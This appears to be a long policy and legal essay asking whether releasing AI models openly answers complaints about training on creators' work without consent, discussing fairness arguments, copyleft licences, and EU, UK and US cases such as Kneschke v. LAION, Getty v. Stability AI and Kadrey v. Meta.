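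Bozenhard leaves the details of a property right for later work. In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, legal scholars propose giving copyright holders a new right over AI training, while *Why training AI can't be IP theft* (2025) opposes any such right. Neither McIntyre's arguments nor Bozenhard's depend on how many companies hold the resulting models.

### How the four explanations judge wider access

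Comparing four cases separates the issue of consent from the issue of concentration. In each case, a developer trains a model on the work of many creators. The creators either agree or don't, and either one company keeps the gains or everyone can use the model freely.

| Why it is wrong | Consent, one company gains | Consent, open to all | No consent, one company gains | No consent, open to all | Does wider access change the verdict? |
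|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of permission | Fair | Fair, if they agreed to open release | Unfair | Unfair | No |
| Taking labour | Fair | Fair, if they agreed to open release | Unfair | Unfair | No |
| Unfair division | Unfair if creators get too little | Less unfair, perhaps fair | Unfair | Less unfair, perhaps fair | Yes, in part |
| Enclosure | Perhaps unfair to others who share the commons | Fair, if the commons stays healthy | Unfair | Fair, if the commons stays healthy | Yes |

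With consent, nobody can complain that they weren't asked, but consent doesn't settle every case in the first column. An illustrator who needs the money may accept a very poor deal, and the contributors to a commons can't give permission on behalf of everyone else who relies on it.

Step 3 therefore fits two of the explanations, unfair division and enclosure. Someone who accepts only those two could reach the strong conclusion that wide access removes the unfairness, but someone who also thinks creators have a right to refuse can conclude only that it removes part of it. To reach the strong conclusion, a defender of the replication argument has to show that the first two explanations are mistaken, and facts about how many models exist can't show this.

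"Open to all" is also an ideal. Capability spreads within months, but most of the income still appears to go to the owners of proprietary models, so the real situation is between the two columns.

It also matters which model is open, because one developer's open release doesn't show that another developer had permission to use creators' work. People often overlook this when they use the replication argument to defend a company's proprietary model by pointing to somebody else's open one. BigCode's later release of StarCoder, for example, didn't change what code GitHub had used or how it had used it. A rival's release can still make the division of gains fairer, because a free alternative limits what GitHub can charge.

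### An illustrator who loses work to a free model

A fifth case shows how the gains are divided. Suppose an illustrator sells 80 commissions a year at $500 each, and 20 clients who each ordered one picture a year switch to an image model. If the model is a $10-a-month service, each of those clients pays the company $120 a year. If it is a free model that they run on computers they already own, they pay almost nothing.

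| | Illustrator | The 20 clients | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid service | Loses $10,000 | Save $7,600 | Takes in $2,400 |
| Free model | Loses $10,000 | Save $10,000 | Takes in nothing |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why opening a model may do little for the people it replaces. The illustrator loses the same amount whether the model is open or closed. Clients already got most of the gain, and opening the model gives them the company's share too. The illustrator might even lose more, because a free model would probably attract more clients than a paid one.

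The four explanations judge this case differently:

- The developer still needed permission to train on the illustrator's pictures, whoever took the commissions.
- On the Lockean view, the illustrator's labour still helped to build a competing tool without permission.
- The division of gains is better in one respect, because no company profits, but the illustrator is no better off. Whether it is fair depends partly on who the clients are. A large game studio that stops hiring illustrators is different from a blogger who could hardly afford one.
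- There is no enclosure, since the illustrator can use the model too.

The free model also makes compensation harder to arrange. The illustrator can ask the company behind a paid service for money, but the savings from a free model are spread across twenty clients, who each saved $500 and didn't train it. A tax or levy might collect some of those savings, but a claim against the developer wouldn't, because the developer never received the money.

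There is some evidence that artists have lost work this way. Goetze reports that Greg Rutkowski and other artists saw less interest in their paid work as models learned to imitate them, and the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Stability AI say that imitations are "siphoning commissions". These claims come from people with a stake in the matter, and Goetze gives no figures for the losses.

Consent wouldn't necessarily protect the illustrator either. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on AI Art* argues that artists would have "essentially, the same set of problems" if Stable Diffusion were just as good but contained no copyrighted work, because clients who can't get one style will often accept another. Another replies that this underestimates the harm from imitating particular people, such as scam accounts that copy an artist's style and pretend to be that artist. Both could be right, since a licensed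 model might prevent many impersonations while artists still lost most of their commissions to it.

The loss of income is partly a separate complaint from the lack of consent. Many people would call the loss ordinary competition, since a cheaper illustrator who won the same clients would have done nothing wrong. Goetze answers that no human competitor works at the speed and scale of generative models.

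The LessWrong commenters disagree about whether artists' incomes matter other than as a way to get art made. One argues that copyright exists to benefit the public, so producing art without people would be "100% a win for society". Another replies that making art is one of the most general human potentials, and that losing it would affect everyone. Someone who takes the first view will probably find nothing unfair in any of the five cases, so they don't need the replication argument.

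### The case for shared tools

The replication argument works best as a claim about what people owe each other, and not just about market shares. O'Brien's call for open tools rests on something like this reasoning:

1. Every creator draws on a culture that other people made.
2. What a model learns is mostly this shared culture, such as how shadows fall or how programmers name variables, and very little of it comes from any one person.
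3. Everyone should be able to use tools made from shared culture.
4. An open model gives everyone that ability, including the creators, and leaves their original works where they were.
5. So no one is excluded, and no one has a complaint about the division.

The first premise is hard to deny, and Goetze's Lockean argument relies on it too. If artists may build on stories and techniques that nobody owns, they can't claim to have made their work entirely by themselves.

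The second is plausible for most pictures, since each accounts for only a few bytes of Stable Diffusion's weights. A free model could also be worth more to most contributors than money. If a company divided $60 million equally among Stable Diffusion's training pictures, of which there are about 600 million, it would pay 10 cents for each. An artist with 200 pictures would get $20, and many people would prefer a good image model to that.

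The defence can also explain what is wrong with proprietary models without opposing the technology. Requiring everyone's permission would let some people keep the benefits of a shared culture from others. Sandberg writes that AI images draw "on the common pool" and let many more people make pictures. But Sandberg also thinks most people would agree with two conflicting principles: that anyone should be free to express themselves in images, and that creators should control how others use their images. The defence accounts well for the first principle but gives little weight to the second.

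Premise 2 also has an important gap. A model may contain mostly general patterns, but the developer had to use particular works to find them, and many of those works still had owners. Goetze distinguishes the building blocks of culture and works in the public domain, which anyone may use, from works that still belong to someone. Nobody owns the way shadows fall, but it doesn't follow that a developer may copy a living artist's paintings to learn about it.

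### Whether a free model is a fair return

When developers train a model on creators' work without consent, releasing the model for free is better than selling access to it, because everyone can use it, including those creators. But the creators still had no say in how their work was used, and free access to the model doesn't give them an income.

A benefit in kind can be a fair return if the person chooses it. About a quarter of the artists in the American survey described earlier would donate their work for training or didn't need to profit from it. If a developer asks these artists and offers an open model in return, nobody has reason to object on their behalf. But many professional artists never use generative AI, so a free model would not benefit them, however much others value it.

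The creator must also be able to use what they receive, since the right to download a model is worth much less to someone who can't run it. Illustrators are better off here than programmers, who can't run the best open code models at home. A programmer can rent access from a company that hosts one, often cheaply, but will again be paying to use a model trained on programmers' code.

Wide access is hardest to defend as an answer to the unfairness when creators lose income. Suppose the illustrator who lost $10,000 starts using the free model and saves 100 hours a year, worth $25 each. The $2,500 benefit still leaves the illustrator $7,500 worse off. Someone who has never drawn anything gets the same free model and loses no income. Equal access therefore tends to give the largest net benefit to people who had no illustration work to lose, many of whom contributed nothing to the training data.

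A defender of open models could reply that access was never meant as payment. People don't get better roads for paying more tax, and a public library lends to everyone. This is a reasonable way to think about a shared tool, but if the free model isn't a return for the creators' work, it can't answer the complaint that they deserved one. The defender then has to argue that the creators were owed nothing, or that the public benefit was large enough to override their refusal.

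Societies do override owners for public benefit, as when copyright expires. But a legislature normally makes that decision, after a debate in which owners can take part. A start-up that collects pictures and publishes the weights of a model trained on them has made the decision for everyone, and releasing the model freely doesn't give the company the authority to do so.

The defence does show that, at least as far as fairness is concerned, a developer who has trained a model on other people's work should generally share it rather than keep it. But it is a weak excuse for not asking those people for consent.

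### Copyleft programmers

Developers offer most creators an open model only after using their work. Copyleft programmers use licences such as the GPL to make sharing a condition before anyone uses their code. Bot Populi describes the purpose of copyleft as a constant supply back to the common stock.

A programmer's permission can depend partly on openness. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) argues that training on copyleft code goes against the will of some developers, who believed in free software enough to add a legal clause to their work. Kühn wrote that software freedom is the goal and copyleft "a strategy to reach that goal". A programmer who agrees might not object to a model that anyone could study, change and share, but still object strongly to Copilot.

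Free-software licences set the same conditions for every user, so even here concentration isn't quite the issue. A very large company that shares its changes complies, while a hobbyist who distributes a changed program and hides the source code does not. A firm that distributes a program built on GPL code must release its source even if someone else publishes a similar program. Step 1 of the replication argument, that anyone can train a comparable model, therefore doesn't answer a copyleft programmer, because the model trained on the programmer's code has to be open.

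In 2026, the Free Software Foundation urged Anthropic to give users its models along with the complete training inputs, settings and source code. It had learned that Anthropic's training data apparently included a book to which it holds the copyright, a biography of its founder Richard Stallman, under a free licence that allows use for any purpose without payment. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, the Foundation said that if it ever joined a lawsuit over such training and found a violation of its licence, it would ask for "user freedom as compensation". The headline makes legal action sound more imminent than it was, since the Foundation also said that it had limited resources and had to choose which disputes to pursue.

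The Foundation doesn't consider a model free just because its weights are public. In a statement quoted by FOSS Force, it says a machine-learning application isn't free unless all its training data respects users' freedom. In slides for a 2025 talk at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, it adds that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. Most of the best-known open models don't qualify because they come without their training data.

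The Software Freedom Conservancy asks for even more. Its *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024) describes an ideal coding assistant under the motto "FOSS in, FOSS out, and FOSS throughout", where FOSS means free and open-source software. All the training data would have a free licence, and people would use the assistant only to write free software. The second condition excludes uses that most open models allow, such as a company downloading StarCoder to write proprietary programs.

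The Software Freedom Conservancy takes a more practical line in its June 2026 *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*. It acknowledges that no existing system meets the ideal, but accepts the use of proprietary assistants as "an appropriate strategic compromise" where they can massively speed up work on free software. It also advises programmers to put a copyleft licence on what they write with these tools. This is close to valuing a benefit in kind, but the advice concerns using models that already exist. The Conservancy doesn't say that the benefit gave anyone permission to train them.

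### Making models copyleft

Existing licences don't clearly extend to models. The Conservancy says the effect of training on licensing obligations "remains undecided", and the Open Source Initiative's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data* finds no legal certainty about how share-alike terms apply to a model's output. Several proposals are meant to make the condition explicit.

Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Contextual Copyleft*, propose a licence that extends copyleft from training data to the model. According to Digital Watch, a developer who trained on code under this licence would have to make the model's architecture and training data freely available. Shanklin and colleagues expect this to give programmers more control and encourage open models. They also warn that people could misuse those models directly, so they recommend the licence only alongside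 regulation of AI use.

The French consultancy inno3 has drafted a narrower text in *An "AI Model Component" Note for Open Source Licenses*. It compares a model's weights to a compiled program, which a computer can run but people can't easily change without the source. Under the note, someone who distributes a copyleft program with a model built into it should supply what people need to retrain the model, including the training code, the settings, and either the data or a description good enough to assemble an equivalent set. The note mainly protects people who receive the program, and it doesn't give programmers a claim over a model simply because it was trained on their code.

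| Proposal | When it applies | What the developer shares |
|---|---|---|
| Software Freedom Conservancy's ideal | Voluntary | Model, software and training data, all under free licences |
| Contextual Copyleft licence | When a developer trains on code under the licence | Model architecture and training data |
| AI Model Component Note | When someone distributes a copyleft program that includes a model | Weights, training code and settings, and the data or a description of it |

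Copyleft has a further weakness when companies offer models as services, because many licences require sharing only from people who distribute a work. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) explains that a developer who shares a model trained on works under a Creative Commons share-alike licence must use the same licence, but one who keeps the model private and sells access to it does not have to. A commenter on Slashdot made the same point about the Foundation's demand, since Claude's users never receive the weights. A licence meant to keep models open could therefore bind only the developers who were already willing to release them.

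The Affero version of the GPL, a free-software licence, requires people who run a modified program as a network service to offer its source code to the users. A copyleft licence for training data would need a comparable clause to reach hosted services such as Copilot or Claude. Even with that clause, the licence may not apply. *Share Alike and ML*, a report on European law, identifies copyright exceptions as one of the main difficulties, because a developer who may train without a licence need not accept its conditions.

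Sharing the model wouldn't meet every condition either. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* points out that a model falls outside a licence that requires credit to the extent that it copies from works under that licence. This is true even if its developer gives the model away. Creative Commons has since proposed CC signals, which The Living Library's *A New Social Contract for AI* describes as "soft governance" through declarations and social expectations. The signals let creators say what they want in return for reuse, but they depend much more on developers' cooperation than a licence does.

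## Whether the law treats open models differently

Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer from copyright law in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States, but it can affect what the developer owes to creators. EU law exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, and several laws give more leeway to noncommercial research, which open developers often say they do. However, distributing the weights may itself infringe copyright, a risk that proprietary developers avoid by keeping their weights private.

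### What the AI Act asks of open developers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and to inform companies that build the model into their own products. Atkinson notes that the Act excuses open-source developers from both duties, but still requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including creators' opt-outs, and to publish a summary of the content they used for training.

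Recital 104, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's rules, gives the reason that an open-source release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. Anyone can inspect the published weights and architecture, so extra documentation for users may add little, but a creator can't tell from the weights whose work went into them. Mozilla's audit supports the recital, since none of the sixteen open releases it covered came with a full data recipe.

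The lighter duties also exclude some open models. The licence has to let people use, change and redistribute the model, so a model with a noncommercial licence, such as FLUX.2 [dev], probably doesn't qualify. Models that the Act classes as a systemic risk don't qualify either, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one. By the usual estimate, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would pass that threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of training. Atkinson puts the training data of Meta's Llama 4 at 30 to 60 trillion tokens, so Moonshot may well have used more than 16 trillion.

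### The mining exceptions and LAION's dataset

The more important EU rules for creators are in a copyright directive of 2019. It lets people copy works for text and data mining, which means using software to analyse large amounts of material for patterns. The directive has two exceptions:

- Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions mine works they can lawfully access, for scientific research. Creators can't opt out.
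- Article 4 lets anyone mine such works for any purpose, including profit, unless the rights holder has opted out. For work published online, the opt-out has to be machine-readable.

Neither exception mentions open release. Under Article 4, a company has the same freedom and the same duty to respect opt-outs whether it keeps its model private or gives it away. Article 3 gives researchers more freedom, whether or not they publish anything.

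The leading case concerns LAION, the German non-profit behind LAION-5B, a dataset that Stable Diffusion's developers used. The dataset contains only links and descriptions, but CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* explains that LAION had to download each picture to check its description. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued over LAION's copy of one of his pictures.

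LAION had found the picture on a stock agency's website. The agency's terms, written in ordinary language, forbade downloading content with automated programs, and Kneschke argued that this was a valid opt-out, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. He lost in September 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. Hamburg's appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, said in its press release *KI und Urheberrecht* that LAION could rely on Germany's version of Article 4. The agency's clause therefore didn't count as an opt-out.

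According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, the appeal court also held that LAION could use the research exception because it is a noncommercial association that does AI research. Under that exception, even a machine-readable opt-out would have made no difference.

Openness helped LAION indirectly, because the lower court treated the free publication of the dataset as evidence that LAION's purpose was noncommercial, even though companies could download it too. But the research exception protects only the organisation doing the research. A company that trains a commercial model on LAION's links has to copy the pictures again, and to do that it has to rely on Article 4 and respect opt-outs.

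Kneschke appealed again, to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reprints the court's announcement of a hearing on 3 September 2026. On 9 September, Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) reported that the judges seemed ready to refer the case to the EU's highest court. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of their decision. As of early December, LAION has won twice, but the law isn't settled.

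### Whether a model's weights contain copies

Suppose a model has memorised a song so well that its weights legally contain a copy. If the model is proprietary, that copy stays on the company's servers, but if the developer publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them also gets the song, and 100,000 downloads could mean 100,000 unlicensed copies. The question of whether weights can be a copy therefore matters most to developers who publish them. Courts in London and Munich answered it differently in November 2025.

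Getty Images, which licenses photographs, brought the London case against Stability AI. Tobitt (2025) reported for Press Gazette that Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that anyone trained Stable Diffusion in the United Kingdom. Getty kept a claim of secondary infringement, which covers people who import or distribute an infringing copy made elsewhere. This claim depends on the model reaching the country, as a downloadable one does.

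The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted part of Getty's argument. She read the word "article" in the statute to include intangible things, so a downloadable model could in principle be an infringing copy (Wilkins, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, 2025). Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such a copy because its makers had copied pictures while training it, but she called this "entirely misconceived". Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes her finding that the model's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy".

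The judge later allowed Getty to appeal on secondary copyright infringement, but stressed that she had made no ruling on the withdrawn training claim, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The Court of Appeal took up the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, and its judgment is pending. Even a win for Getty wouldn't settle whether developers may train in Britain on unlicensed work.

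In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs when asked. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as copying them into the weights. It also held, according to the official text on Gesetze Bayern, Bavaria's legal database, that the mining exception covers copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but not copies made in training the model. OpenAI's appeal is pending before the higher court in Munich.

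The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the facts than on the law. The lyrics of a hit song appear on hundreds of websites, so they recur in training data, whereas most pictures contributed only a few bytes to Stable Diffusion. One model may therefore memorise some works while the other memorises hardly any. On the law, the judges seem to disagree. It was enough for the Munich court that the model could produce the lyrics on request, even though nobody could read them in the weights, while the London judge's reasoning depended on whether the weights store a copy.

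Atkinson cites research which found that Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books, including *1984*, almost entirely. He argues that Meta probably distributed *Harry Potter* each time someone downloaded a Llama model that had memorised it. This conclusion would follow from the Munich court's approach, and probably from the London judge's too if someone showed that the weights store the book.

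### Who answers for the output

Open release may reduce a developer's responsibility for what a model produces. The Munich court held OpenAI liable for material that ChatGPT recited because OpenAI controls the service. It said control can pass to a user who deliberately provokes an infringing answer, but not to one who types a simple request. When a developer publishes a model's weights and someone else runs it, that operator controls the service, and a court following this reasoning might consider the operator's liability first.

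The EU's highest court will soon consider outputs as well. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's advisers, gave an opinion in a case about Google's Gemini. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that he suggested Google could be liable when Gemini's answers reproduce news articles. dasTECHNO's *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026) reports that his opinion would leave training mostly permitted. The judges don't have to follow the opinion, but if they do, Google will have more reason to filter Gemini's answers, whereas the developer of an open model can't add a filter to copies that people have already downloaded.

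American law has a similar gap. A company is vicariously liable for someone else's infringement if it profited directly from the infringement and could have controlled it. Meta can't control a copy of Llama on a stranger's computer the way OpenAI can control ChatGPT. Atkinson objects that a company shouldn't escape liability by choosing to give up control, and would hold it responsible for releasing a model it knew was likely to infringe. Whether the developer is liable matters to creators because suing one developer is much easier than finding and suing thousands of users.

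### The four factors of fair use

American law has no exception for open-source models. It does allow fair use, which courts decide case by case by weighing four factors.

| Factor | What the court considers | Where openness could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education, and whether it does something new with the work | Noncommercial research helps the developer, but a company can give away a model and still aim to profit |
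| Nature of the work | How creative the original is | Not at all |
| Amount used | How much the developer copied, and how much reaches the public | Users can remove the filters that keep copied passages out of a model's output |
| Effect on the market | Whether the use harms sales or licensing of the original | A free model may harm them more, because more people can make substitutes |

Atkinson points out that it can be hard to say whether a free model is commercial. Hugging Face gives models away partly to attract customers for its other services, and Meta's chief executive has told investors that the company benefits from its open releases.

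The U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report on training doesn't treat openness as an advantage in itself. The Office considers noncommercial research likely to be fair use as long as the model doesn't reproduce the works in its output. It thinks a developer exceeds fair use by using vast amounts of work to make competing content for profit, especially if the developer got the work illegally. It also says that training is most transformative when the model is meant for research or for a closed system limited to tasks that don't replace the originals. A developer who publishes weights usually can't enforce such limits the way a company that controls its service can. Courts are free to disagree with the report, which the Office issued as a pre-publication version in May.

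### Kadrey v. Meta

*Kadrey v. Meta* is the best test so far of fair use for an open-weight model. Thirteen authors sued Meta for training Llama on their books, which it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports that he found the use highly transformative, so the authors needed a decisive win on market harm, and they had no evidence of it.

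Meta argued that its open weights benefit society, but this did not decide the case. Judge Chhabria treated the training as commercial, even though Llama is free to download, because Meta expected to make money from its models. He also wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with competing works. An author who can show this might have a stronger case against an open model than against a proprietary one, because nobody can limit how much an open model's users produce.

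In June 2026, the authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Other rights holders have brought related suits. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) reports that a case by the publisher Entrepreneur Media will go to trial on 3 May 2027, after a February hearing that could decide some issues early.

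MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that an appeals court has since upheld a finding of infringement against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research service on material from Westlaw, a competitor. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on Llama, but it shows that training isn't always fair use.

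### The cases over Stable Diffusion and Copilot

*Andersen v. Stability AI* raises the same question as the Getty case, but under American law. Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023, and later added Runway. They argue that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of their pictures, so distributing the model infringes their rights. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let this claim proceed, along with a claim that Stability AI had induced others to infringe by giving them the model. He decided only that the claims were plausible. The artists couldn't bring the second claim against Midjourney in the same form because it doesn't release its weights.

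In July 2026 the car-photography company Evox sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt, saying they had trained on at least 100,000 of its pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

The programmers who sued GitHub over Copilot relied on a different law, which prohibits removing copyright information, such as the author's name or licence notice, from a work. They said that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without this information. On 16 September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the claim. Judge Miller wrote in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026) that when Copilot writes code, it creates a new work that never had the notice, so it doesn't remove anything from an existing copy. The court declined to consider whether GitHub had removed the notices while preparing the training data, because the programmers had not properly preserved that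 argument.

In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, welcomed the ruling as a win for programmers and internet users. The ruling protects StarCoder's developers as much as it protects GitHub, since an open model also writes new code without notices.

The ruling doesn't cover fair use, because the programmers weren't suing for ordinary copyright infringement. Two breach-of-contract claims remain, based on the licences and terms that applied to the code. Openness could affect these claims, since publishing a model might meet a licence's requirement to share, but not a requirement to give credit.

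### Atkinson's argument against an exemption

Atkinson thinks the law should hold open and proprietary developers to the same standard. Giving away a model doesn't excuse copying that would otherwise be unlawful, and Atkinson sees little evidence that open models do more good than proprietary ones. Together, open models could do at least as much harm to copyright owners as proprietary models do. Hugging Face hosts nearly two million models, and hardly any creator could afford to sue over more than a few.

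Much of the argument concerns the word "research". Ai2, Atkinson's former employer, used the word 30 times in a submission to the Copyright Office. Yet it releases models and datasets under licences that allow commercial use, when a research-only licence would serve scientists just as well. People have downloaded Llama more than a billion times, and Atkinson doubts that so many downloads were for research.

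James Grimmelmann, a legal scholar whom Atkinson quotes as taking the other side, said that to a degree "being open and sharing weights is a kind of public service", and he could imagine judges being less sceptical of Meta for this reason. Judges may well weigh that benefit under the first fair use factor, but that would not be a general exemption, and in *Kadrey* the market evidence mattered more.

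### Data laundering

Atkinson's most serious charge is that non-profits pass other people's work on to companies. A research group collects material under rules that favour research, cleans it, and publishes it for anyone to use. A company that couldn't have relied on those rules then downloads the result. Atkinson calls this data laundering, by analogy with money laundering, and describes several ways in which it happens:

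- **A licence that covers only the collection.** Ai2 publishes datasets under ODC-BY, a licence for databases. It gives no rights to the individual texts inside, so users are supposed to check each one, and Atkinson thinks almost nobody does.
- **A new licence for other people's work.** The researchers behind DataComp-LM, a set of 240 trillion tokens taken from the web, released it under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use. The people who wrote the text had not agreed to this.
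- **No attention to the licence at all.** The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of academic researchers, found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets and got it wrong for more than half.

The comparison with money laundering is unfair in one respect, because laundering is meant to hide where money came from and LAION published the web address of every picture. Atkinson concedes that a dataset may obscure its sources only incidentally. Passing through a non-profit also does not make the material legal for the next user, at least in Europe, where a company still needs its own copyright exception. But companies have little to fear if nobody checks, and by the time a creator objects, the non-profit has already done the expensive work of collecting and sorting.

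The same datasets that let outsiders compete with OpenAI also save large companies work, so making data available to everyone doesn't by itself favour small developers over large ones.

### A safe harbour for researchers

Atkinson still proposes a safe harbour for some research. A developer could use work that the law would otherwise put off limits if the developer were a non-profit, did mainly scientific research, released everything under noncommercial share-alike licences, and gave access only to verified researchers. Other developers could ask a democratic body for an exemption. Those who train only on licensed or public-domain work wouldn't need one.

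The best-known open projects would not qualify:

| Project | Non-profit | Mainly research | Noncommercial, share-alike licence | Verified researchers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | Yes | Yes, by its stated purpose | No | No |
| The Stack | No, two companies ran it | Partly | No | No |
| Olmo 3 | Yes | Atkinson has doubts about Ai2 | No | No |

Atkinson notes that nobody knows whether copyright protects a model's weights. If it doesn't, a noncommercial licence can't bind people who get the weights from someone else, so the only reliable way to keep companies from using the model is to control who downloads it.

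That condition also makes the safe harbour incompatible with the replication argument. A model that only verified academics can download doesn't help Pei's free-software groups or an illustrator who wants a free tool. Its developers could study how models work, but they couldn't give the public an alternative to Copilot. A lawmaker who wants open models to compete with proprietary ones would need a broader exemption and would have to justify the burden on creators.

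### The legal cost of publishing data

Defenders of open developers reasonably argue that applying the same rules to everyone can have unequal effects, because a developer that publishes its training data gives creators the evidence they need to sue, while a secretive one does not. For example, Meta's paper on the first Llama named Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, as a source of training data, and the authors who sued in *Kadrey* used this in their complaint. Meta stopped naming its sources with Llama 2.

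Creators can force a company to disclose more in court, but this is slow. Authors sued Meta in July 2023. In October 2026 a judge was still ordering the company to name everyone who had decided to download books from two pirate libraries, and to explain how it had acquired nine terabytes of data it later deleted, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). In a related dispute over magazines, Meta listed only nine issues from 17 years. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me", as Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports.

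Atkinson agrees that published data should make infringement easier to prove, but finds that it has led to few suits. Atkinson counts more than forty American-style lawsuits against generative AI companies, in which only one defendant, Meta, claimed to be open source. That count of one seems too low, since Atkinson elsewhere lists Stability AI among the companies that claim to offer open tools, and both Getty and the artists had sued it. LAION has also spent years in court over a single photograph. Still, most of the defendants keep their models private. These companies usually have more money, so creators may sue them even when the evidence is harder to get.

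An exemption would remove the penalty for publishing data by taking away the creators' claim. Requiring every developer to disclose its data would reduce the penalty and leave the claim intact. The AI Act partly does this by requiring a training summary for both proprietary and open models. But the summary is much less useful to creators than LAION's searchable list. Under the European Commission's template, most developers need to name only the largest tenth of the sites they scraped. An illustrator with a small website could read every summary and still not know which models were trained on her pictures.

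## Whether requiring consent would favour the largest companies

The replication argument treats competition as a reason to worry less about consent. A related argument treats consent as a threat to competition:

1. A good general-purpose model has to learn from millions of works.
2. If the law required permission for each one, developers would have to find the owners and usually pay them.
3. Only the largest companies could afford this, or already own enough material.
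4. So requiring consent would leave AI in fewer hands.

Someone could accept all four steps and still think that training without permission wrongs creators. But creators would then have to choose between having a say over their work and having an alternative to the big companies.

### Shawn Presser and Books3

*The Battle Over Books3 Could Change AI Forever* (Kate Knibbs, Wired, 2023) describes how Shawn Presser, an independent researcher, came to make this argument. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in July 2020, Presser and some friends wondered whether they could recreate it. They needed books, and Presser suspected that OpenAI had got some of its own from a pirate library. He found copies from another pirate library, Bibliotik, converted them to plain text and had a collection of around 196,000 books within a week. He named it Books3, after OpenAI's Books1 and Books2.

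A data-archiving group called The Eye put Books3 online that October, since Presser and his friends couldn't afford to host it. EleutherAI, which some of them went on to found, included it in The Pile, its public collection of training data. Meta and Bloomberg trained models on Books3.

In 2023 the Rights Alliance, a small Danish anti-piracy group, found at least 150 of its members' works in Books3 and sent takedown notices to the sites hosting it. The Eye and another site complied, and Bloomberg said it wouldn't use Books3 for future models. Presser thought people who wanted Books3 taken down were choosing a world where "only billion-dollar corporations are able to create these large language models". He also thought it was reasonable for people to refuse to let their work be used, and had recently been in touch with Spawning, the start-up that collects artists' opt-outs.

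Several lawyers quoted in the article shared his worry. Kieran McCarthy, who specialises in data scraping, said that OpenAI or Meta could keep a lawsuit going indefinitely while a small organisation could not. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, pointed out that a crackdown can't be retroactive, so companies that had already trained on such collections would keep the benefit. Matthew Butterick, one of the lawyers suing Meta, replied that a lawsuit could also stop large companies if the authors won.

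The Electronic Frontier Foundation makes the same case about licences. It expects a licensing requirement to leave the field to companies that already own large amounts of data or can afford a deal with someone who does. Its example is Ross Intelligence, which Thomson Reuters' lawsuit over Westlaw put out of business before the appeals court had ruled. However, Ross was a direct competitor, so Thomson Reuters had a reason to refuse it a licence at any price. Most novelists and illustrators don't compete with the developer who wants their work, although they may once the model is finished.

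### Whether Atkinson's reply succeeds

Atkinson quotes Presser's remark and answers that it "fails in practice". Books3 came out in October 2020, and nearly five years later a handful of rich companies still dominated generative AI. They had advantages besides data. They could pay for training runs such as Gemini Ultra's, which cost an estimated $191 million, and Meta was offering researchers pay packages of $10 million to $100 million.

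Presser said that small developers need collections like Books3. Atkinson's reply shows that having one isn't enough, which is compatible with Presser's claim. To refute Presser, Atkinson would have to show that small developers could have done as well without the books.

The history since then is also inconclusive. After the Books3 takedowns, Chinese developers came within months of the leaders, which suggests that nobody needed that particular collection, but they may have used others. DeepSeek's 2024 paper on DeepSeek-VL, a model that handles text and images, reports using about a million e-books from Anna's Archive, a different pirate library.

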